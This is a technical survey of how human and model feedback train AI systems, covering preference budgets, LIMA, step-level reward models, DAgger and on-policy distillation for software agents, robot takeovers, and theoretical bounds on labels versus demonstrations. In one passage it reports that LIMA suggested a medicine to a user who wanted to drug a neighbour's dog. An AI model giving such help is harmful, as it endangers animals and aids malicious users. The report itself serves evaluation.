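In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained models more than 1,000 times with different mixtures of written answers and comparisons. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. The comparison stage mainly used *direct preference optimization*, which trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

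With fewer than 1,000 examples, written answers alone worked best. With more examples, it usually helped to make a larger share of them comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them written answers.

Using only comparisons worked badly, especially for grade-school math. The untrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and the training method penalizes large departures from the starting model, so the model never properly learned to work through a problem in steps. Training first on worked solutions, using less than a tenth of the budget, improved results by 15 to 20%. The same problem arose in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent needed to see roughly what success looks like before comparisons could help.

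These budgets assume that a written answer and a comparison cost the same. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) tested other price ratios and found that the exact split of the budget mattered less as written answers became more expensive.

### A thousand examples and no comparisons

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used no comparisons. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model, which had previously learned only to continue text, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a consistent, helpful style. Another 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

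Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

In tests with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers both helped, but using up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not. A few added examples could still fix a specific weakness. LIMA often lost track of conversations, failing in 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample conversations, a new version failed in one of 46.

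They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge from its original training text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a few demonstrations should be enough. There are several reasons to doubt that this holds in general.

LIMA and DaVinci003 differed in their original training, so comparing them can't isolate what human feedback contributed. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a version of LIMA with comparisons, which would have been the direct test. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on one task at a time, performance kept improving with more written answers, and adding comparisons helped further once there were more than about 1,000 examples. They also cite earlier work in which performance kept improving, but each further gain required a much larger increase in data. In LIMA's test of data quantity, a language model graded the answers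 only for helpfulness, on a six-point scale, so the test may have missed gains in accuracy.

LIMA was also less reliable than commercial models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but only to six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog, it suggested a medicine.

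The figure of 1,000 also leaves out much of the human work. Zhou and colleagues describe writing varied prompts and consistent answers as laborious and hard to scale. The 400 Stack Exchange answers each had a score of at least 10, so together they had received thousands of votes from readers. LIMA therefore depended on people's judgments of other people's answers, although it used no comparisons of its own answers.

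### 800,000 judgments of single steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected human judgments on a far larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model solved competition math problems one line at a time, and people marked each line as positive, negative or neutral. The training data contained about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

This is evaluative feedback, since a mark doesn't give the correct next line. In an early phase, people could write their own line if all the model's suggestions were bad, similar to how an expert teaches in DAgger. But the solutions often got stuck in reasonable lines that led nowhere, or in bad ones that needed constant correction. After about 40,000 marks, the researchers dropped this approach and had people judge complete solutions, stopping at the first wrong line.

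The job required mathematical skill. Applicants marked 30 test solutions and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept checking their work afterwards. If each mark took ten seconds, which is a guess, 800,000 marks would take about 2,200 hours.

A reward model learned to predict the marks. Its score for a solution is the probability that every line is correct:

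score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Here p_i is the predicted chance that line i is correct. A single doubtful line is enough to give a solution a low score. Ten lines with p = 0.99 score 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

The reward model chose one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. A second reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, did worse but needed no human marks. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, the first model scored 72.9% and the second 63.8%, while taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

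The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. They used the large reward model in place of people to mark the same solutions both line by line and as a whole. Line-by-line marks still worked better. A mark on a whole solution shows that it contains a mistake but not where.

The researchers also tried to save labor by mostly showing people wrong solutions that the reward model had rated highly. In the small-scale test, this made each mark about 2.6 times as useful. They used the step marks only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

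### Who does the judging in 2025 and 2026

Raghavendra and colleagues point out that leading developers usually don't disclose what they pay for human input, so published research gives only a partial picture. It shows a large difference in price between human and machine judgments. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives an early estimate for comparisons of summaries. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the cost of the human labels used to build a set of reward models, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares current prices.

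| Source | Human comparison | Comparison by a model |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | not given |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $0.01–0.02 |

The price of a cent or two per comparison includes writing the task. In Banerjee and colleagues' setup, one model plays the user, based on a randomly chosen persona, and writes two replies. A second model judges the pair 32 times, with the replies in random order, and the majority decides. For training a helpful assistant, $1,000 buys about 98,000 of these comparisons, compared with 769 from people.

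They used both kinds of data to train three models with seven or eight billion parameters. At every budget up to $1,000, model-made comparisons did at least as well as human ones. Most of the improvement from model-made comparisons came from the first few hundred dollars, while human data kept improving the models as spending grew. With 10,000 human comparisons, which cost $13,000, two of the three models became more helpful than they had with any amount of model-made data. On summarization, human data remained worse than model-made data.

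These results depend on the assumed price. Banerjee and colleagues based their estimate of $1.30 on the cost of a 2022 project. At Skywork's prices, the same 10,000 comparisons would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. In the final tests, another language model judged which answers were better, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the models that made the training data. However, its choices matched those of two human judges about as often as the two judges agreed with each other.

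Human comparisons are therefore still useful, especially where they can guide a much larger automatic effort. Skywork's developers used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who worked over about nine months and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per comparison. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to an initial set brought almost no improvement, but adding carefully filtered ones helped.

Judging individual steps now relies even less on people. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes a system that turns each step of a solution into a separate logical claim and checks it with Z3, an automated reasoning program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses checks based on the kinds of input and output each part of a program should have. In both cases people contribute by writing the checking rules, much as Pomerleau wrote a steering rule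 instead of demonstrating recoveries.

Such checks need a precise definition of a correct step, which many tasks don't have. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that when a model answers questions by searching documents, the value of one action often becomes clear only from the final result. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses another language model to mark the steps of such searches. The researchers marked 50 attempts by hand, using the same written criteria as the marking model, and agreed with it on 84% of steps.

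They also had a more advanced model repeat the marking. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two models was 0.82 on final answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on whether a piece of reasoning had added anything useful. The researchers think the last figure is low because the question is subjective, so human markers might not label these steps consistently either.

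## When the per-step teacher is another model: software agents

Labeling every step an agent takes is slow and tiring for people, and their labels are often inconsistent. A stronger language model can label thousands of attempts instead without tiring. In May 2026, researchers used DAgger in this way to train two small models to fix software bugs, and the better one solved 29.8% of the problems in a standard test. No one labeled any steps by hand, but the method still depended on earlier human work, such as the tests that show whether a bug is fixed.

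A software agent starts with a bug report and a copy of the program's code. In each turn it writes reasoning and a command, such as a search or an edit, and the computer returns the result. The state is the record of the attempt so far, and the action is the next turn. If the agent edits the wrong file early, dozens of later turns may build on that mistake, so covariate shift matters here as much as in driving.

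A model teacher also avoids two problems that human teachers had. Its reaction time doesn't matter, because the program waits for each answer. And it writes each label in the same form as a command it would carry out itself, whereas the Berkeley students' mouse labels often differed from what they did at the controls.

### Scoring every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probability for each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from an AI company, describes the method as a relative of DAgger. If π is the student's policy and π_E the teacher's, the penalty for token a in state s is

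penalty = log π(s, a) − log π_E(s, a)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the penalty is −0.47, and training makes it more likely. The average penalty over the student's own tokens is the *reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero only when the two models' probabilities match.

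In one example, a student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and overlooks that ice melts. The words that begin this reasoning get a high penalty, but the wrong final answer gets none because it follows predictably from the text before it.

In its simplest form, this gives evaluative feedback on every token, since a high penalty doesn't show which token would have been better. Other versions do show that, because they compare the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens.

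The teacher can score a whole answer in a single pass, without generating any text. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, which reached 74.4% on a math competition test with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%.

Per-step teaching by another model has two weaknesses that show up with software agents. It needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal. An untrained student also gets stuck early in a long task, so the teacher uses much of its compute to score attempts that are bound to fail.

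### Sharing the turns between student and teacher

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. At every turn, the teacher writes what it would do next, and the student learns to imitate this text. The researchers tried two ways of deciding whose turn the computer actually carries out:

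- **Turn by turn:** the computer carries out the teacher's turn with probability β and the student's otherwise, as in the original DAgger.
- **Student first:** the student works alone for a randomly chosen number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher finishes the attempt.

In the turn-by-turn version, β was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. In the other version, the student's opening stretch tended to grow longer during training. The teacher does more early in training because the student can't yet get far alone. Before training, the smaller student submitted no solution in 48% of its test attempts. With the teacher's help, even early attempts reach the later stages of a task, where the student also needs examples.

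With β = 0.6, the student still takes about 16 turns of a 40-turn attempt. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this schedule, because β stays well above zero.

Each of the five rounds included 512 attempts, for a total of 2,560. If an attempt took 30 turns and a programmer needed a minute to write a label for each turn (both numbers are guesses), labeling every turn would take 1,280 hours.

### Results on real bug reports

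SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems whose descriptions and tests people have checked. Li and colleagues used the 466 that ran on their system. The table shows the share each student solved.

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
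| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, student first | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn DAgger beat the next-best method, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points at the two sizes, or about 18 and 17 problems. Each success rate has a standard error of about two points, so either gain could be partly due to chance, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes.

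The comparison with imitation is less evenly matched, because the imitation data contained only 684 attempts. When the researchers matched the amount of training data for the smaller student, imitation peaked at 20% on a 100-problem subset, while DAgger reached 26%. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it could do with more.

These students are small and far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Even an older 32-billion-parameter system that Li and colleagues list for comparison solved 36.6%. The study also doesn't show how to teach a model that has no stronger teacher.

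In most of its failures, the smaller student submitted a repair that didn't work. Only about ten of its 466 attempts ended without a submission. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the main remaining obstacle is the limit on how much text the student can handle, because more than half of the attempts without a submission reached that limit.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, provide separate evidence for combining student states with teacher actions, as DAgger does. They trained three models on four kinds of interactive task, such as office work and online shopping. DAgger's combination gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 cases. The success rate was lowest in all 12 when the student also wrote the current turn and the teacher only supplied probabilities.

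Even a good teacher has fewer options when it must finish a command the student has started. In one test, 80% of the teacher's actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole turn, but only 56% were when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. Gao and colleagues also got the best results by using more teacher-written attempts early and more student-written ones later, which supports reducing the teacher's share gradually.

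Still, labels on the student's own attempts aren't always necessary. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on fixed teacher attempts could match on-policy distillation when combining the skills of several teachers. The advantage of teaching on the student's own attempts may also take time to appear. In *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, take over from a small student partway through simulated science experiments. Fixed recordings from the same teacher worked better for the first two passes through the tasks, then stopped helping. After five passes, the student with the live teacher was 13% ahead.

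### Automated takeovers for robots

*TILDE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two models in place of the person who takes over from a robot. A reward model estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete. If a robot folding a dishcloth makes no clear progress for six seconds and the job doesn't look finished, the system stops it and a large pretrained policy takes over as the teacher. The system keeps the attempt only if the teacher then completes the task.

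The researchers collected 30 episodes per task this way and another 30 with human takeovers, as in HG-DAgger. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

| Task | Time per usable episode, human | Time per usable episode, automated | Score, human | Score, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a dishcloth | 96 seconds | 49 seconds | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| Putting pens in a cup | 47 seconds | 31 seconds | 80.6 | 80.6 |
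| Putting a drink in a box | 39 seconds | 20 seconds | 63.3 | 69.2 |

With 60 automated episodes, the folding score rose to 65.3, the same as with 30 human-corrected episodes. Each set took about 48 minutes to collect, but the automated one didn't need an operator to watch and correct the robot. Someone presumably still had to unfold the cloth between attempts. The match is very approximate, because each folding score comes from only 12 trials.

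In this comparison, the students also learned from the teacher's predicted actions, whichever way the episodes were collected. When they learned only from the recorded actions, human corrections worked better on two of the three tasks.

In simulation, the teacher rescued 78% of attempts instead of 55% when it took over 50 steps earlier. But students trained on the earlier rescues succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 81% for those trained on the later ones, because the earlier rescues were much like ordinary demonstrations.

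The method works only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, so Lu and colleagues excluded tasks with irreversible failures. They also collected only one round of corrections.

### When the teacher is wrong

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly also copies its errors. Let y be the correct output, t the teacher's and s the student's. With squared errors,

E[(y − s)²] = E[(y − t)²] + E[(t − s)²] + 2E[(y − t)(t − s)]

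The left side is the student's error, and the first two terms on the right are the teacher's error and the imitation error. If s = t, only the teacher's error remains, as *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) points out. The student can beat its teacher only if the last term is negative enough, which means that the student tends to differ from the teacher in the direction of the correct answer. Practice with tests can encourage this, unlike pure imitation.

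*SWE-growth* (2026) combines a teacher's guidance with self-play. One student solved 20 software tasks that neither it nor its strong teacher had solved before. Another student, which had solved 199 of 731 tasks, learned from a slightly weaker teacher that had solved 192, and then solved 25 tasks that both had missed. Some of these successes may be luck, since results vary between attempts. The student with the strong teacher solved 65 tasks it had previously missed, but failed 44 it had previously solved.

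A weak teacher can also undo earlier progress. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that had improved at math through reinforcement learning, using its earlier version as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. A larger teacher from the same family pulled it down to about the same level, despite scoring slightly higher than the student. Teachers that had gained new skills through further reinforcement learning helped their students. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore transfers only the difference between a weaker and a stronger model, so the student can learn the improvement without copying the rest of a small model's behavior.

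Test scores are a poor guide to choosing a teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 produced better students than a teacher with higher test scores. According to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher's usefulness depends on whether its token scores separate the student's correct attempts from the wrong ones.

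A teacher's action can be good in itself but wrong for a student that can't follow it up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, restarted attempts from the same state, once with the student's action and once with the teacher's, and let the student continue alone. Where the two models disagreed most, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of decisions and success into failure in 10.8%. Another comparison found that in 20.6% of these decisions, the teacher could usually finish the task after its own action but the student rarely could. DAgger's recovery cost assumes that the expert acts after a mistake, so it doesn't account for the student's inability to continue.

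To address this, the researchers gave extra weight to the teacher's scores at turns where its action had rescued the student. They also rebalanced the other weights. Together, these changes raised the success rate on an online shopping task from 28.0% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 45.7%. The method requires a way to check whether each attempt succeeded.

### What people still supply

The student software agents practiced on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports with code and tests. The DAgger students learned from any attempt that ended in a valid submission, whether or not it passed the tests. The imitation method used the tests to select which of the teacher's attempts to train on, and the tests also measured the final results.

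Tests can also be used to train the teacher. The software teacher for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) first imitated recorded agent attempts, then practiced repairing code and received a reward only if its repair passed hidden tests. Its per-step labels therefore give the student information from tests the student may never run.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that when examples with checkable answers are scarce, they should be used to train models that can already explore and find better behavior. Token-by-token teaching should then pass the results on to other models. This reduces the human effort needed for each student, because one set of tests can improve a teacher that then labels the work of many students.

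Robots still need demonstrations. Lu and colleagues used 200 demonstrations for folding and 100 for each of the other tasks to train both the student and the teacher. The teacher had already learned from large robot datasets. A simple program can't check a folded cloth, so they wrote scoring rules, such as half credit for a fold that took several tries.

People may also have to explain the task to the teacher. In Gao and colleagues' study, the teacher was a copy of the student with access to written advice. For household tasks and online shopping, the researchers drafted this advice by hand after studying failed attempts, and another model then refined it.

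Writing tests takes different skills from labeling. The person who writes a test has to define a correct result but doesn't have to choose each command that leads to it. Later student models can be trained with the same test without more human work, but if the test is faulty, every model trained with it can learn the wrong behavior.

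## What a unit of human effort buys: labels, demonstrations and comparisons compared

Redundant labels matter much more when a person provides them than when a language model does, because a model can label every step of thousands of attempts. Theorists disagree about whether a person helps an agent more by labeling its states or by demonstrating the task, and the answer depends largely on how they measure the person's effort. If they count labeling an attempt as the same effort as demonstrating one, labels have no general advantage. If they count each label separately, labeling can help the agent more for the same effort.

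### When each attempt has one price

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behavior cloning with the log loss, which adds a penalty of −log π(s, a) for each recorded action a in state s. Let N be the number of demonstrations, R the range of the total reward in one attempt, and Π the set of policies the agent could learn. Leaving out constants, they proved that

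J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ R log|Π| / N

Here J is the average total reward, so the left side is the gap in reward between the expert and the agent. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and its logarithm is about 10 for 22,000 candidates. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so for them |Π| is replaced by a count of policies that differ noticeably from one another. The horizon T doesn't appear in the formula.

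A short argument shows why, if all the candidates and the expert are deterministic. Let ρ be the chance that a candidate departs from the expert's choices at least once in an attempt. An attempt with no departure earns the same reward as the expert's, so the gap is at most Rρ. The chance that this candidate agrees with all N demonstrations is

(1 − ρ)^N ≤ e^(−ρN)

Summing this over all candidates gives at most |Π| e^(−ρN), which is tiny once ρ is well above log|Π|/N. So a candidate that fits every recording very probably has a ρ of about log|Π|/N or less, and multiplying this limit by R gives the bound.

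The older T²ε bound is still correct, but it is stated in terms of ε, the error rate per step. Suppose R = T and the agent goes wrong in one attempt out of N. Its expected loss is at most about T/N, whether it errs at every step of that attempt or makes one early mistake that ruins the rest. However, ε is 1/N in the first case and only 1/(NT) in the second. The older analysis arrived at T²/N by combining the first case's high error rate with the second's lasting damage, but the two can't occur together.

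In the earlier parking-lot example, where the agent took the wrong exit in 60% of drives, the two bounds, T²ε and Rρ, both equal 360. But demonstrations would quickly rule out such a policy. If its mistakes depend on where the car is parked, the chance that ten demonstrations from random parking spaces all miss the problem is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%.

The horizon can still matter through log|Π|. An agent with a separate policy for each step has far more candidate policies, which brings back quadratic growth. Most current agents use one network for all steps. Foster and colleagues tested such networks on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled to keep R constant, and the gap didn't grow with T. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

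They also proved that no method can beat this rate on every problem, even if it can ask for labels and mistakes are easy to correct. For example, if the road is icy in one out of every N drives, and ice calls for different steering at every step, there is a 37% chance that N drives include no ice. In that case the demonstrations don't show how to steer on ice, and the agent can't get labels for it either, because it can't make the road icy.

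This assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, which few people do. If the expert's choices vary, the worst-case gap is about R √(log|Π|/N), up to constants and smaller terms. With R = 100, log|Π| = 10 and 40 demonstrations, the gap is 50 instead of 25, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Using labels doesn't avoid this slower rate in general either.

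Practice doesn't necessarily reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needs. An agent can infer a reward function from demonstrations and then practice to maximize it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a related measure of error also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Earlier guarantees for this approach were weaker than those for cloning, even though it requires access to the environment and cloning doesn't.

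### When each label has its own price

On the icy road, one label would be enough to teach the agent how to steer, but DAgger asks for a label at every step of the drive. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count the cost per state. Their method, STAGGER, asks for one label per attempt:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy.
2. The program picks one step of the attempt at random.
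3. The expert gives the right action for that state.
4. The program updates the policy and starts again.

After n labels, again leaving out smaller terms, the gap is at most uT log|Π|/n, where u is again the recovery cost.

To compare this with cloning, let a recorded state-action pair cost 1 and a label cost C. The price of n labels is then nC, which would buy nC/T demonstrations. Putting that number into the cloning bound gives RT log|Π|/(Cn). Labels have the better guarantee if

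C < R/u

R/u is the ratio of the worst outcome of an attempt to the worst effect of one mistake. If a single mistake can cause the worst outcome, u equals R, and labels would have to take less effort than recorded pairs for labeling to be the better choice. Li and Zhang expect labels to take more, because labeling a whole attempt is usually more work than demonstrating one.

For a task with T = 1,000, R = 100, u = 5 and log|Π| = 10, 10,000 labels give a guaranteed gap of 5 × 1,000 × 10 / 10,000 = 5. At C = 4, the same human effort yields 40 demonstrations, which give a guaranteed gap of 100 × 10 / 40 = 25. The table shows how the result depends on C.

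| Cost ratio C | Demonstrations for the price of 10,000 labels | Gap with demonstrations | Gap with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| 20 | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 400 | 2.5 | 5 |

These figures are guarantees and don't predict how well an agent will do. The full cloning bound has an extra factor of 8, which would raise the 25 to 200. That is more than the total reward available, so the bound for 40 demonstrations would guarantee nothing, even though the agent might do perfectly well.

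Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robots, with trained neural networks as the experts. STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many annotations. Its advantage was larger on the harder tasks, and Li and Zhang suggest that for Walker, a two-legged robot, labels could be worth collecting even at C = 3.

The proof assumes a deterministic expert whose policy is in Π, and it covers only actions chosen from a fixed list. The robots' actions were continuous, so these tests don't check the theorem directly. The analysis also ignores the time that attempts take. In the example, 10,000 labels require 10,000 attempts, which at ten steps per second would keep a physical robot busy for up to 278 hours, not counting the time to reset it.

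### The cost ratio in seconds

Li and Zhang assumed values for C rather than measuring it. If C is measured in the teacher's time, it can be roughly estimated from the earlier cases. In the kart game, a label given at game speed took as long as a recorded step, so C was 1. Replaying the recording at a third of normal speed, as the drone pilot did, raises it to 3.

STAGGER's labels would probably take longer, because each concerns a single moment from a different attempt and the person has to work out what is going on. If a demonstration records ten steps per second, each pair takes a tenth of a second, so C = 4 allows only 0.4 seconds per label. At three seconds per label, C is 30, which is above the break-even value of 20 in the example, so demonstrations would have the better guarantee.

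Labels compare better with demonstrations when a step is a large decision, such as which object to pick up, because demonstrating that step also takes several seconds. The theory also assumes that a label matches what the expert would actually do, and the Berkeley students' labels often didn't.

Takeovers need a different calculation. Li and Zhang note that a short corrective demonstration may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately. But if watching between corrections takes as much effort as steering, C was about 3.3 in the first round of the box-folding study by Allshire and colleagues and 6.7 in the second.

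People can sometimes correct a robot's failures without having to watch for them. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest for robots, describes a simulator that saved the states in which the robot had failed. The developer loaded one, corrected the garment for a few seconds and handed control back while other simulations ran in parallel, so the work took little more human time than the corrections themselves. But the simulated robot was so hard to control remotely that the policy soon folded better than the developer could. A version of this method for the real robot proved much more useful.

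### Demonstrations and labels together

A person can provide both demonstrations and labels. Li and Zhang also propose WARM-STAGGER, which first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then uses labels to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is never much worse than that from demonstrations or labels alone, though the demonstration part can be up to a factor of T weaker than cloning's.

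They constructed a task in which the combination takes far less human effort. In driving terms, a car follows the edge of a cliff, where any wrong turn destroys the car. The expert occasionally drifts onto a safe slope and steers back. A wrong turn on the slope leads to a rest area, which the expert never enters.

Demonstrations don't show how to leave the rest area, so a cloned policy can get stuck there unless it has learned almost the whole slope. An agent that learns only from labels keeps falling off the cliff and sees little else. An agent given both learns to drive along the cliff from the demonstrations and to leave the rest area from a few labels. In a simulation with 200 cliff states and 1,000 slope states, starting from 800 recorded pairs greatly reduced the number of labels needed. Starting from 200 pairs left the agent with much of the cliff still to learn.

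On the simulated robots, Li and Zhang used between an eighth and a half of the annotations for demonstrations. At C = 2, a well-chosen mixture did better than either source alone. This supports the usual practice of starting DAgger or takeovers from a cloned policy, but the best share of demonstrations depends on the task, and the teacher may not know it in advance.

### When the agent can't copy the expert

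The results so far assume that the agent can represent the expert's policy. If it can't, labels may help for a reason unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can make up for a poor first one. An agent with only demonstrations must learn the complicated rule, while an agent that gets labels on its own states can choose badly at first and learn the simple correction.

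*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. Suppose an expert driver can pass a parked car equally well on either side and chooses by some elaborate habit. An agent would have to learn the habit to copy the driver, but it only needs to know that both sides are equally good to drive as well. The paper's method, OVI, therefore learns from a class of possible value functions Q(s, a), which give the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert then takes over. The expert still supplies only actions, in states the agent reaches.

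An agent can provably learn efficiently from an expert's labels if one of its possible value functions is the expert's, even if it can't represent the expert's policy. The same condition isn't enough with demonstrations alone. Knowing only the reward function isn't enough either, even with labels, because it doesn't show which actions lead to the rewarding states.

In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer and received either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of labels. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer. DAgger also had labels, so labels alone didn't solve the problem.

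This result may matter for small models that learn from large ones. It is less useful for planning a person's time, because the number of labels needed for OVI's basic guarantee grows with the fifth power of T, although Viano and colleagues describe variants that need fewer. In their experiments, ten rounds were enough.

### When an action is a number

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on ρ, the chance that the agent departs from the expert at least once. An agent almost never matches a continuous steering angle exactly, so ρ is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

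The earlier example of two cars that need opposite corrections can be reduced to one line. Let x be the distance from the center of the road and let the next position be

x_(t+1) = ξ ρ₀ x_t + a_t

Here a_t is the steering action, ρ₀ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert stays at x = 0, so the recordings don't reveal ξ. If the agent steers in proportion to its distance from the center, a_t = k x_t, each step multiplies that distance by the absolute value of k + ρ₀ or k − ρ₀, depending on ξ. These two numbers are 2ρ₀ apart, so at least one has an absolute value of ρ₀ or more. With ρ₀ = 1.05, an error of one centimeter can grow to 1.3 meters in 100 steps.

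This simplified car drifts away if no one steers. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for systems that naturally damp disturbances, the exponential growth described earlier can be a factor of 1.05^T with simple, smooth policies. In some systems without natural damping, the factor can be 2^T for any method that learns only from demonstrations. In both cases the growth stops at a ceiling. They also found that ordinary cloning is safe if the expert's own trajectories are spread out enough that the recordings cover the area around the usual path.

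*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two remedies for this that don't require a person to keep labeling the agent's states. If the system damps disturbances by itself, the agent can carry out several actions before checking the state again, which gives small errors time to die out. Otherwise, the program can add noise to the controls during some of the demonstrations.

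Unlike DART, this method uses a fixed amount of noise in all directions, so no one has to return after each round to adjust it. On a simulated two-legged runner, the method worked about as well as those with repeated rounds when it used enough noise. On a humanoid figure, DAgger and DART could do worse than simple noise. The proof assumes the expert can recover from these disturbances.

For continuous control, comparing only labels with demonstrations is too narrow, because the kind of demonstration also matters. An agent may learn more from an hour of slightly disturbed demonstrations than from an hour of perfect ones.

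### Bits per answer

Neither side of this dispute covers comparisons, because the theory deals with experts who supply actions. Information theory provides a rough common measure for labels, demonstrations and comparisons. A comparison contains at most 1 bit. A label that picks one of K actions contains at most log₂ K bits, which is 2 for a choice among four driving commands and 4.9 for the 30 steering directions in Pomerleau's network.

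These limits give a minimum number of answers. Singling out one of 22,000 policies takes about 14.4 bits, which means at least 15 comparisons, or 8 labels that each pick one of four commands. The worked example used 10,000 labels and still left a gap. Most labels in such a task only repeat information the agent already has.

An answer's average information depends on how predictable it is. If the program gives one answer a probability of p, a two-way choice contains

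−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A yes-or-no answer that has probability p of being yes carries an average of 1 bit of information at p = 0.5, but only 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99. If an agent only has left to learn how to drive on an icy road, thousands of labels from dry days contain almost no information about it. Methods that choose which questions to ask are designed to avoid uninformative answers, with mixed success.

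Mistakes reduce the information further. If one in ten answers to a two-way question is wrong at random, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits. Labels contain errors too. If a person always steers too far, collecting more labels from them won't average out the error.

The ranking also changes when effort is measured in time. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person provides at most a third of a bit per second. Someone choosing among four commands five times a second provides up to 10 bits per second, at least 30 times as much. The real difference is much smaller because most commands repeat the previous one.

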